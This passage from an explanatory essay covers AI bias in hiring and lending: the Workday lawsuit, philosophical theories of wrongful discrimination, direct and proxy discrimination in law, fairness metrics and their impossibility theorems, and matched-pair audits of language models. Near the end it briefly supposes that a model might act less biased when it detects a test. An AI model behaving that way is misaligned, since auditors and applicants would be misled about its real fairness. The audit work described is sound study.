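On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin mostly refused to dismiss the latest additions to the suit, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She held that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday's conduct at its headquarters in the state even when the applicant and the job are elsewhere. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people using "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment. A claim on behalf of Asian American applicants failed on procedural grounds. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates.

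Workday denies the allegations. It says that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". If true, that would be a good defense against a charge of disparate treatment, but it does not answer the claim about employment gaps. A recruiter may well regard a gap as a matter of qualifications, and people who have been seriously ill are more likely to have one.

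## Does it matter morally why a model decided as it did?

Courts treat a decision's effect, the ground on which it was made and the motive behind it as separate questions. Moral philosophers disagree about which of these makes discrimination wrong.

Most philosophical accounts start from a definition that leaves open whether discrimination is wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, to discriminate against someone is to disadvantage them because of a trait they have. "Because of" can mean that the trait was one of the decider's motivating reasons, which are the considerations the decider counted in favour of the treatment. It can also mean only that the trait causally explains the treatment. The model Unspoken denies 40 Black applicants it would have approved if they had been White, so it plainly discriminates in the causal sense. It discriminates in the motivational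 sense only if a model can have reasons.

### What makes discrimination wrong?

One answer, from Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, is that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, and that harm to people who are already badly off matters most. His account supports judging a model by its outputs and by what happens to people afterwards. It doesn't value equal approval rates for their own sake, so closing the gap Unspoken found by denying more White applicants would only add to the harm.

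Yet some discrimination seems wrong although it harms nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who fires a woman because he dislikes women. He blames her performance so convincingly that nobody ever learns the truth, she finds a better-paid job, and women in general are no worse off. He still seems to have wronged her. A defender of the harm account can reply that the man has a bad character but did nothing impermissible, which is hard to believe. A better reply is that a rule against all discrimination prevents more harm than a rule with exceptions, because discrimination usually does harm and people left to decide for themselves when theirs is harmless would often get it wrong. This reasoning applies particularly well to a lender. Some of the 40 applicants whom Unspoken denies may find cheaper loans elsewhere, but the lender can't know which ones, and its model will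 keep making the same kind of decision about thousands of others.

Deborah Hellman looks instead at what the treatment expresses. In her view, discrimination is wrong when it demeans someone, which means that a person with power over them marks them as having lower moral status. Whether an act demeans depends on history. Employers have long used sex to put women down, so firing someone for being a woman demeans her, while firing her for the number of syllables in her surname would only be bizarre. An act can demean without a hostile thought or a hurt feeling, so the account can cover decisions that no human made. It applies most directly to what people can see, such as a lender's policy and the explanations it sends out. A letter that gives race as a reason for refusal is plainly demeaning. It is harder to say what Unspoken's decisions express while nobody knows that it penalises Black applicants.

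Critics doubt that a demeaning message matters in its own right. A tourist who repeats a foreign word, unaware that it is a slur, breaks a convention of respect. But if the word hurts nobody, it is unclear that he did anything wrong, so perhaps such messages matter only when they cause harm or come from a bad attitude. One reply is that an act's meaning is the attitude that observers could reasonably attribute to the person in the circumstances, and few would attribute contempt to the tourist. On that view, a lender that keeps using Unspoken after seeing the results of a matched-pair test expresses indifference to Black applicants, whatever its managers feel.

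Sophia Moreau thinks no single feature explains why discrimination is wrong in every case. She argues that discrimination fails to treat people as equals, and that it can do this by keeping their group in a subordinate position in society or by denying them a good they need to participate fully in it. It can also take away their *deliberative freedom*, her term for the freedom to make choices about their lives without having to consider how a trait such as race might count against them. An applicant who worries about whether to put her full first name on a loan form has lost some of that freedom, even if she gets the loan.

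Moreau's account mostly supports looking at outputs, but across many lenders and many years, because one lender's approval rates are little evidence of whether a group is subordinate. Several critics, including Hellman, object that lost freedom and denied goods matter only because they add to subordination, so the theory really has one wrong, not several. Moreau replies with cases in which only one of the wrongs occurs. An auditor doesn't need to settle this dispute, since the same lending decisions are evidence for all of the wrongs.

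### Disrespect and intention

The remaining accounts locate the wrong in the decider's mind. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander originally held that a discriminator acts on a false judgement that the victim has lower moral worth. Arneson (2006), in *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?*, defines wrongful discrimination as treating someone differently because of unwarranted animus or prejudice against people of that type. The treatment doesn't have to be worse. Arneson imagines somebody who repays a Jewish creditor only because he thinks Jews are pushy and expects trouble. She gets what he owes her, but he is still guilty of wrongful discrimination, which no test of his behaviour towards her would reveal.

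A thought experiment about two scientists raises a problem for Alexander's version. Suppose that animals are the moral equals of humans. One scientist performs painful experiments on animals because he falsely believes they are inferior. Another performs the same experiments while accepting that they are equals. The first scientist does not seem more disrespectful than the second, so the falsity of his belief can't be what makes his conduct disrespectful. Benjamin Eidelson concludes that disrespect lies in how people deliberate. Both scientists give the animals' interests less weight than they deserve, and an employer who fires a woman for her sex does the same with her interests.

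These accounts support the standard for reasons, especially the demand that stated reasons be faithful, because a decider's real attitude may differ from what it writes down. They also give some support to the lenient internal standard, since examining a model's internals may be the best way to find out what it responded to. They don't support the strict internal standard, because none of them makes it wrong for a model merely to contain information about race. Dormant encodes race but doesn't use it, so its decisions involve no prejudice and don't harm or demean anyone because of race.

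All versions of the disrespect account assume that a bad reason can make an act wrong. Judith Jarvis Thomson denied this. In an example that Arneson takes from her, a man gives his wife what he believes is poison, but it is the medicine she needs to survive. Giving it to her was the right thing to do, and his intention reflects on him without making the act impermissible. T. M. Scanlon argues similarly that the reasons behind an act usually bear on its meaning and on how much blame or praise the person deserves. A person who rescues a drowning stranger in the hope of a reward still acts permissibly.

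If this held without exception, the reason for a model's decision could never make the decision wrong. Alexander later accepted the argument and concluded that it defeats the disrespect account. Arneson replies that we can assess an act together with its intention, and that the combination may be wrong even if the act alone is not. Scanlon himself makes an exception for discrimination. Employers have wide discretion over whom to fire, yet it seems impermissible to fire someone because she is a woman.

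Garrett Cullity and Daniel Wodak argue that acting on contempt for a marginalised group is part of what gives the group its low standing, so the attitude itself contributes to the harm. This is plausible for a prejudiced loan officer, but it applies to a model only if the model has attitudes or if people take its decisions to express someone's attitudes.

### Can a model have reasons?

Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, writes that a machine-learning system "is not motivated at all". It receives a task, such as predicting who will repay a loan, and finds the features that predict the outcome. The Stanford AI Lab gives an extreme example of a bank that predicts its customers' incomes knowing only their sex. Suppose the bank has equal numbers of men and women, and the men earn 50,000 on average and the women 40,000. A model that predicts 45,000 for everybody will be 5,000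 too low for the average man and 5,000 too high for the average woman. Training removes both errors by making the prediction depend on sex, even if nobody involved thinks badly of women.

On this view, the disrespect accounts don't apply to models, because a model has no hostility and no opinion about anyone's moral worth. It also can't discount an applicant's interests, because it gives no weight to anybody's interests.

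A different view starts from implicit bias. A manager may sincerely believe that race is irrelevant, yet treat Black candidates worse without being aware of it. He still seems to discriminate, even though he doesn't consciously count race as a reason. Eidelson's explanation is that the manager's representation of a candidate's race can function tacitly as a motivating reason. If something is a reason because of its function, awareness is unnecessary. A pattern in a model's activations could serve the same function by carrying the information that an applicant is Black and pushing the decision towards denial.

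This functional view is attractive partly because researchers can test it with the same experiments that show whether a model uses race. Those experiments would show that race is among Unspoken's reasons but not Dormant's or Income-only's.

The functional view may attribute reasons to too many things. When smoke sets off an alarm through a sensor, we say smoke is the reason the alarm went off, but nobody thinks the alarm had a reason. The biased manager differs from the alarm in more than complexity, since he can learn about his bias, be ashamed of it and change how he runs interviews, which is part of why people hold him responsible. A language model that writes out considerations for and against a loan looks more like a reasoner than an alarm does, but only if those considerations are the ones that affect its decision.

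It is therefore safer to say that a model has grounds for its decisions, and to leave open whether it has motives. Grounds are enough for the causal reading of "because of", and for a distinction between direct and indirect discrimination that doesn't involve intent. Discrimination is direct if the explanation of why somebody was worse off includes a representation of their trait, and indirect otherwise. Unspoken discriminates directly in this sense, and if Income-only discriminates, it does so indirectly.

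Proxies complicate this, because a model can respond to something that stands in for a trait. Hellman discusses a life insurer that is not allowed to use genetic information. Its model predicts claims using membership in a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. Membership is predictive only because members tend to have the gene, so using it looks like genetic discrimination. The account of proxies based on past injustice would not cover this case, because people would join such groups even in a society that had always treated them well. Hellman concludes that what counts as a proxy for a protected trait depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects the trait, so those questions have to be answered first. If she is right, measuring correlations more precisely won't settle whether a model is really deciding based on race.

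### The model, its developer and its deployer

A legal test can examine the grounds for a decision without asking about motives. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023) argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* that some common forms of algorithmic bias may be direct discrimination. This challenges the broad consensus that the law should deal with biased algorithms mainly through indirect discrimination, which concerns their effects. The difference matters because a defendant can generally justify only indirect discrimination.

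Kelly-Lyth's *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (2023) describes two ways a model could discriminate directly. The model may use an inherently discriminatory criterion, for example by giving a lower score to anyone who attended a girls' school. The EU's Court of Justice has treated pregnancy as such a criterion because it is so closely related to sex. A model may also learn a prejudice from past decisions, such as a preference for traits common among men if the recruiters whose choices it was trained on favoured men. Kelly-Lyth and her co-authors regard this as equivalent to implicit bias, which British courts already treat as direct discrimination in a human.

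Suppose a hiring model for sales jobs gives higher scores to candidates who speak slowly, and men tend to speak more slowly than women. If the model learned this from recruiters who preferred men, the discrimination is direct and the employer has no defence. If slow speakers sell more, the discrimination is at most indirect and the employer can try to justify it. But if they sell more because clients prefer men, Kelly-Lyth thinks the discrimination could again be direct, since clients' preferences do not excuse an employer.

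The same model, with the same parameters and scores, could be lawful or unlawful depending on how it came to favour slow speech. Evidence of how it did so would be in the training data, not in the model's outputs, explanations or activations. Kelly-Lyth sees this as an advantage over human decisions, because a court can examine a model's training data but has nothing comparable for a recruiter.

The argument's proponents acknowledged a gap in it a year later. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) concede that judges have decided cases of unconscious bias intuitively, and that the case law gives no clear test that would transfer to a machine. They therefore consider only inherently discriminatory criteria, and ask whether a model contains a criterion inextricably linked to a protected characteristic (*proxy capacity*) and whether it applies that criterion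 in a way that leaves somebody worse off (*proxy use*). An algorithm's ability to predict skin colour from photographs of faces, for example, would not be discrimination if the algorithm never used it.

The courts' test resembles the distinction between encoding and using a trait, but it requires a much tighter link than a correlation, so a postcode would probably not qualify. The courts have not said whether the criterion and the characteristic must overlap completely, or whether 80% or 90% would be enough. Weerts and colleagues also note that a link may appear only when a model combines several features. A model could perhaps combine a name, a postcode and a school into an internal representation that tracks race far more closely than any of them does alone. It is unsettled whether a court would treat that representation as a "criterion", and the question is important for language models.

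Under either version, knowing about race is not in itself an offence. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025) stress in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* that British law has no general ban on knowing or considering a protected characteristic. But treating someone less favourably because of that characteristic is unlawful, even where it does predict the outcome. EU insurers could use sound actuarial data to set premiums by sex until the Court of Justice ended the practice in 2012. Similarly, the Stanford bank could not defend lower limits for women on the grounds that its predictions were accurate.

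The law must also decide who is liable when a model's grounds for a decision are discriminatory. An employer whose paper scoring sheet deducts five points from anyone who attended a girls' school is liable whatever the clerk who fills it in was thinking. Kelly-Lyth argues that replacing the clerk with an algorithm does not change that. It might in Australia, where the law requires a "person" to engage in the discriminatory treatment.

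A model's grounds and the motives of the people around it can also differ morally. Suppose a racist lender buys Dormant in the false belief that it rejects Black applicants. Like Thomson's would-be poisoner, he has a vile purpose, but the loan decisions are fine. If a well-meaning lender buys Unspoken, her decisions are objectionable, and whether she is to blame depends on what she knew and what she should have checked. Moreau has compared unintended indirect discrimination to negligence, a failure to give other people's interests enough weight when deciding what to do. That description fits a lender who skips a matched-pair test to save an afternoon's work, and a developer who trains a model on the decisions of loan officers with a known record of prejudice.

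Even if models have no attitudes, an automated decision can therefore involve much of what the disrespect accounts condemn. The disrespect is that of the people who build, buy and keep the model, and the evidence for it is what they knew.

### Two models that always decide alike

Suppose two models would give the same decision on every possible file. Someone who cares only about outputs will say they are equally fair, since no applicant could do better with one than with the other.

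If two models agree on every possible file, they give the same decision f(r, x) for every race r and every set of other details x. Changing an applicant's race then changes one model's decision exactly when it changes the other's, so the models can differ only in how they reach their decisions. Dormant and Unspoken do not meet this condition, even if they happen to agree about one batch of applicants.

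Two more hypothetical models, *Plain* and *Forked*, both approve anyone whose debts are below a limit and deny everyone else. Plain checks only the debts. When the debts are above the limit, Forked also infers the applicant's race from the name, then denies Black applicants through one branch of its network and White applicants through another. An auditor who altered the race information inside Forked would not change any decision, because both branches end in denial. By the usual test, Forked encodes race but does not use it, even though inferring race is a step in every denial.

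A human parallel suggests that Forked is less fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a manager who fires a woman because of her sex, when a more senior manager would have fired her anyway for leaking trade secrets. Her sex made no difference to whether she kept her job, but the manager still seems to have discriminated.

The parallel is weak because the manager's attitude offends us, and nothing in Forked's design gives a reason to think it has contempt for anybody. A Black applicant whom it denies has debts that would have led it to deny anyone, and she will get the loan if she pays them down. Forked's use of race can't change the outcome in any case, so it is a weak ground for complaint even if race counts as one of Forked's reasons. Someone who holds the functional view could insist that it does count, since it lies on the causal path.

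The argument from identical behaviour also counts against models with no internal representation of race. Suppose that the loan files don't state race. One model estimates it from the name, postcode and school, and penalises applicants it classifies as Black. Another doesn't represent race but has memorised a penalty for each combination of name, postcode and school, and these penalties match the first model's. Lippert-Rasmussen and Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argue that discrimination through a perfect proxy is a separate kind, neither direct nor indirect. Courts may have to classify it, but the memorised penalties are morally no better, because both models deny loans to the same people.

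People who favour judging internals usually reply that nobody observes a model's behaviour in every possible case. A form with 30 yes-or-no questions can be filled in more than a billion ways, and a file of ordinary prose can vary in far more, but auditors test only a few thousand cases. Two models may agree on all of those and differ elsewhere, and knowing how each one works helps to predict where. It also helps to predict how updates could affect them. If an update relaxed Forked's branch for White applicants but not its branch for Black applicants, White applicants with high debts would start to get loans that equally indebted Black applicants could not. Plain has no separate branches to relax, so a certifier who understood both models would have a good reason to prefer it even while their decisions were still identical.

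This is a strong reason to look inside a model, but it makes internals important only as evidence about behaviour, because the worry about Forked is about what it or a later version will decide.

Some moral unease about Forked may remain even so. A post office could have separate queues for Black and White customers, equally long and leading to the same clerk. Everyone would get the same stamps at the same speed, but the arrangement would still be demeaning. Forked resembles the two queues, so Hellman's account explains the unease better than harm does. However, the queues demean people because somebody set them up and everyone can see them, whereas training produced Forked's branches and at first nobody knows they exist. Once the lender knows, keeping them is a choice. If removing them would be only a small burden, the lender has some reason to do it, even if it is certain that no decision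 will ever change.

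## What can tests of a model's outputs show?

Most auditors see only a model's decisions, not its internal branches. An auditor can add up the decisions a model has already made about real people and compare the totals for each group, which can reveal a disparity without revealing its cause. An auditor can also run a matched-pair test on new files, which can show that a name changed a decision, but not how the real applicants fared.

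### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest group measure is the selection rate, the share of each group that gets the loan or the interview. Under the four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

Income-only approves 70% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants, so its ratio is 0.50/0.70 = 0.71 and it fails. Unspoken approves 60% and 52%, so its ratio is 0.87 and it passes. Dormant and Cancelling both have a ratio of 1. The rule therefore flags only Income-only, in which race has no effect of its own, and passes both models that use race.

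This is less of a failure than it looks, because the rule picks out practices that somebody ought to justify, and a regulator could reasonably ask this lender why income counts for so much. Unspoken's result is more worrying, because Unspoken could deny about 60 Black applicants because of their race, not just 40, before the rule flagged it.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. A lender that approves 98% of White applicants and 90% of Black applicants has an approval ratio of 0.92, which passes comfortably, but it denies Black applicants five times as often as White applicants.

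If a model gives scores, the result of a fairness test can also depend on the cutoff for selection. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. When they counted only applicants rated 5 as selected, the model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. When they also counted those rated 4, it selected White applicants more often, and when they added those rated 3, the rates were nearly equal. The estimates at the higher cutoffs were imprecise, but an employer who could choose the cutoff after seeing the selection rates would have some influence over whether the model appeared fair.

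Small samples are another problem. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on invented files. In one hiring test, Anthropic's Sonnet advanced 50.0% of candidates with White male names and 64.6% of those with Black female names, a ratio of 0.77. Each group had 24 profiles, each submitted twice, so Sonnet advanced 24 of 48 submissions in the first group and 31 of 48 in the second. The four-fifths rule does not account for sampling error, as Morla and colleagues note. This was the only one of their 34 combinations of model, task and prompt with a ratio below 0.8.

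### Error rates and predictive value

Selection rates ignore whether the decisions were right. Other measures compare a prediction with what happened afterwards. Suppose a tool flags some defendants as likely to reoffend:

- The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool flags anyway.
- The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of people who do reoffend whom it fails to flag.
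- The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend.

A model has equal error rates if its false positive rate and its false negative rate are each the same across groups. It has equal predictive value if the same proportion of flagged people in each group are flagged correctly. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden traces the appeal of equal error rates to the idea that people who behave alike should be treated alike, whatever their group, and the appeal of equal predictive value to the idea that a flag should be equally good evidence about everyone who gets one.

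The two measures conflicted over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accurately reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied, also accurately, that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups.

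Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains how that is possible. Let p be the *base rate*, the share of a group that reoffends. Out of N people, pN reoffend and the tool correctly flags (1−FNR) × pN of them. For each correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1−p)N people who do not reoffend gives

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR).

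If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, with PPV at 0.8 and FNR at 0.2 in both:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

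Among people who will not reoffend, the tool is four times as likely to flag someone in the first group as someone in the second. Its selection rates also differ, since it flags 500 people in one group and 200 in the other.

Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 0.05 would mean either missing more people who reoffend or letting the two groups' PPVs differ. To keep PPV at 0.8, the tool could make only 25 wrong flags and 100 correct ones, so it would miss 400 of the 500 people who reoffend. If it could keep all 400 correct flags and make only 25 wrong ones, a flag would be right 94% of the time in the first group and 80% of the time in the second.

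In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. At those base rates, a tool with the PPV and FNR in the table would have false positive rates of about 21% for Black defendants and 13% for White defendants. But "reoffending" in such data means that the authorities recorded a new offence. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and the formula can't be used to work out how much.

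In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a parallel result for tools that give each person a probability and not just a flag. They considered three conditions. *Calibration within groups* requires that, in each group, about 30% of the people given a score of 30% turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. The other two conditions require that people who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups, and that people who turn out negative do too. A tool can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even coming close requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the algorithm with a judge would not avoid the trade-off.

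Error rates are also hard for the mortgage lender to measure. It can't directly count its mistaken denials because it never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid.

### Are these measures requirements of fairness?

If fairness requires every one of these measures to be equal, the theorems seem to show that it is usually impossible. Hedden lists eleven such measures from the literature and treats them as evidence about fairness at best, with the possible exception of calibration.

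His argument uses people who have been given coins. Suppose each coin is labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and the people are in two rooms. In the first room, half the coins have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 10% chance. In the second, half have a 60% chance and half have a 40% chance. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. Half of the coins in each room should land heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet of the coins that land tails, the algorithm predicts heads for 10% in the first room and 40% in the second. Its predictions of heads are correct 90% of the time in the first room and 60% in the second.

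People in the second room seem to have nothing to complain about, since the algorithm ignores the rooms and nobody could make better predictions from the labels. Hedden argues that an algorithm like this can violate all the criteria except calibration at once. If so, the theorems don't rule out fair prediction, because fairness doesn't require most of the standards that they show a tool can't meet together.

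A reply published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts the point for some systems but denies that it covers most automated decision-making today, where it says some of the criteria might still be necessary. A lender doesn't know a borrower's true chance of repaying. Its model has to estimate that chance, and the data may be sparser or less accurate for one group. In that case, the group with more errors has a complaint that nobody in the coin example has. An auditor who finds unequal error rates should therefore ask whether the lender could have had better information about the people it misjudged.

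*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* disputes Hedden's exception for calibration. It argues that we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. If so, fairness doesn't require a model to satisfy any measure of this kind, though any of them could still provide evidence of whether the model is fair.

### How a matched-pair test works

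A matched-pair test avoids the problem of base rates by comparing two applicants with the same qualifications. Social scientists have tested human employers this way for decades, in studies called correspondence experiments or audit studies. They send out invented applications with different names and count the replies.

Gaebler and colleagues needed such a test because their selection rates could not show whether a model was biased or the groups of applicants really differed. They rewrote each teacher's application in eight versions, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, by changing the name, the pronouns and other clues. They then had eight models rate the applications. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones.

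In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) took about 6,000 real American job advertisements and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They asked 14 models to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview, with each model set to always give its most probable answer.

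Only pairs with different answers say anything about race. With GPT-3.5, there were 1,396 such pairs out of 24,024. The White-named candidate won in 953 and the Black-named candidate in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain it, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186.

If names made no difference, this figure would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty. A field experiment that sent about 83,000 applications to large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of White names, so GPT-3.5 was a little worse than the human recruiters.

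As with Cancelling, a gap can hide changes in both directions. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 3.01 points in favour of Black names, but its answers differed in 3,643 pairs (15%). This implies that the Black-named candidate won roughly 2,180 of those pairs and the White-named candidate 1,460.

### Why the studies disagree

Every model in Gao and colleagues' panel released since 2024 either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or sex. Gao and colleagues describe the pattern as a reversal between generations of models, and suggest that it resulted from developers' efforts to correct bias after the initial training. Gaebler and colleagues offer the same hypothesis in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the published version of the Texas study,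 but neither study tested it.

The evidence for a difference between generations is weaker than the evidence for the individual results, because the older generation in the panel consists of one model, and another model from 2023 behaved differently. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) put 9,450 questions about 70 kinds of decision to Anthropic's Claude 2.0, varying the person's age, race and sex. The model was already more likely to give a favourable answer for women and non-White people, and less likely to do so for people over 60. By contrast, the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024) reports that three models used to rank résumés favoured White-associated names 85% of the time.

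An, Huang and colleagues found a more complicated pattern in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), the study of about 361,000 résumés that Kim and Eisler cite. They built each résumé from a random combination of work experience, education and skills, added a random name that signalled race and sex, and had five models score it from 0 to 100. They didn't pair the résumés, but with so many, random assignment makes the groups equally qualified on average, so a difference in average scores must come from the names.

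VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary by the researchers, reports that all five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than White men. GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher than White men, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. If an employer advanced everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of candidates would get through. Black men's chances would be 1.4 percentage points lower than those of equally qualified White men, and Black women's would be 1.7 points higher.

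A test of race alone would almost have missed the penalty for Black men. In the 2024 version by An, Huang and colleagues, which covers only GPT-3.5, Black candidates overall scored 0.07 points below White candidates, because the bonus for Black women offset most of the penalty for Black men. The racial gaps that Gao and colleagues report also combine men and women, so they could hide a similar penalty. The four-fifths rule would have missed the penalty too, because a loss of 1.4 percentage points from about 35% gives a ratio of roughly 0.96, above the rule's threshold of 0.8. VoxDev estimates that a gap of this size could still affect 150,000 Black men in the American labour force.

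GPT-3.5 favoured women in this study and men in Gao and colleagues' study, where the gap was 1.92 points. The studies asked for different outputs, one a score out of 100 and the other a single word, and may have used different versions of the model. Neither supports the general claim that GPT-3.5 is biased against women, which may hold for some prompts and not others.

*Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the measured bias can depend on the wording of the prompt. The researchers asked five models to write an email telling a named applicant the outcome of an application, without specifying the outcome, and collected over two million replies. Overall, acceptance rates for the most and least favoured groups differed by between 1.6 and 3.8 percentage points, and Hispanic men usually did worst. The gap was much larger for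 borderline candidates. When the prompt called the applicant "highly qualified", Mistral-7B accepted 98% or 99% of every group, and when it said "not qualified", the model accepted almost nobody. For "somewhat qualified" applicants, it accepted 53% of White men and 43% of White women, a gap that an audit of only strong and weak candidates would have missed.

Results depend on the task as well as the prompt. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked GPT-4 for numbers, such as how much to offer a named person for a used bicycle, what salary to offer a new employee, or how likely a chess player was to win. They put 40 names into 42 prompts and asked each version 100 times, which gave 168,000 answers. Black women, who had the highest scores in the résumé study, did worst here. When the prompt gave no further details, GPT-4 recommended offering a seller with a White-sounding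 name far more for the same bicycle than a seller with a Black-sounding name.

Relevant figures usually removed the gap. Once the prompt gave the bicycle's guide price of $500, the recommended offers were nearly identical. Descriptions in words were less reliable and sometimes had the opposite effect. Giving GPT-4 more detail about a house it was pricing introduced a racial gap, and some of its answers included an explicit assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive area. The effect of figures should be mildly encouraging for the mortgage lender, whose files are full of them, but these examples involve pricing bicycles and houses, not assessing loan applicants.

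### From answers to actions

Companies increasingly use models as agents that carry out tasks in several steps. A model might answer questions about race evenhandedly and still treat people differently when it acts. Morla and colleagues designed their benchmark to test for this in hiring, lending and medical triage. They gave each profile six names, covering White, Black and Hispanic men and women, and collected 7,909 decisions. Some prompts asked for an immediate decision. Others told the model to reason first, to stage a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or to say whether it needed more information.

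These tests were still single calls to a model, and no decisions were carried out, so the benchmark does not yet test actions. Asking for more deliberation did not steadily increase the disparities, though the study was too small to rule out such an effect. In four of the hiring tests, the differences between groups were too consistent to attribute to chance. White men had the lowest average score in all four, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 behind the highest group. No lending or triage test showed a consistent difference.

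An earlier draft mistakenly reported a substantial disparity because it compared the spread among six groups (the highest score minus the lowest) with the difference between two runs on the same file. The highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers are. For ordinary bell-shaped noise, the spread is about 2.25 times as large even if names have no effect, which is close to the draft's headline figure of 2.4. Readers who see a claim that a model's scores varied "more than twice as much as noise" across several groups should check whether the noise was measured across as many runs as there were groups.

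### What a name can and can't show

Names signal more than race. Morla and colleagues found that impressions of social class from the names they used varied with the race each name was meant to signal. A model that rates a Black-sounding name lower may be responding to race, to class, to how common the name is, or to all of these. Using many names helps rule out a quirk of one or two, but it doesn't separate race from class if most of the names signal both.

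Because they varied names and not race itself, Salinas and colleagues regard the disparities as possible evidence of disparate impact, not disparate treatment, although they acknowledge that some legal scholars disagree. Their caution seems excessive where the names matter only because of the race they suggest. An employer who throws away applications from people with Black-sounding names could hardly defend himself by saying he objected to the names.

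A model can also pass the test while using race. Gaebler and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that deletes names and pronouns before it makes a decision. Swapping the name can't change this model's answer, but the model may still infer race from the rest of the file and penalise applicants for it. The danger is realistic, because when they removed names, pronouns and similar clues from the Texas applications, language models could still infer the applicants' race and sex accurately, and the gaps in selection rates hardly changed. A better test would change every clue to race together, but then the auditor has to decide which differences are only signs of race and which are qualifications, and some, such as a degree from a historically Black college, are both.

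Some biases may never appear in the decisions an auditor chooses to test. Researchers also study a model's associations, for instance by asking it who was late in the sentence "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late". Salinas and colleagues did not test for these associations and warn against treating an audit like theirs as comprehensive. But an association matters to an applicant only if some decision depends on it, and they point out that an association between nurses and women may have little to do with the advice a model gives in a negotiation.

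Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Morla and colleagues submitted every file separately, which hid the comparison from the model but not the artificiality of the files. A short profile with a stereotypical name and a demand for a one-word answer doesn't look much like a real application. If a model showed less racial bias on such files than on real applications, it would appear fairer than it is. Even if the model doesn't detect the test, results from sparse files may not hold for realistic ones, as Karvonen and Marks found.

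### The case for judging by outputs

The strongest reason to test a model's outputs is that they are what affect people. When Unspoken turns down an applicant, she doesn't get the house, whatever the model wrote about her debts and however it represents her race. In *James*, the House of Lords asked whether Mr James would have got in free if he had been a woman. A matched-pair test can answer that kind of question directly for a model, whereas a court has to guess how a human decision-maker would have acted.

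Output tests are also easy for other people to check. Salinas and colleagues consider their audit cheap enough to run routinely before a model's release, and Morla and colleagues say theirs costs under ten dollars a model. The applicant who exposed iTutorGroup only had to apply with two different dates of birth. A company that disputes a result can rerun the test with other names or a different prompt, and so can its critics. The disagreement about GPT-3.5 came to light because two teams could each test the model with their own questions.

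Output tests are cheap enough that a lender can run its own instead of relying on a general study of résumés or bicycles. This partly answers the objection that a test covers too few situations. The lender can take its past applications, change the names, and run them through the model with the prompt and cutoff it uses, concentrating on applicants close to the cutoff. It can repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. Changing the names would not catch a model that infers race from the rest of the file, so the lender should also compare approval rates and look into any gap that differences in income and repayment history don't explain.

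## Can a model's stated reasons be believed?

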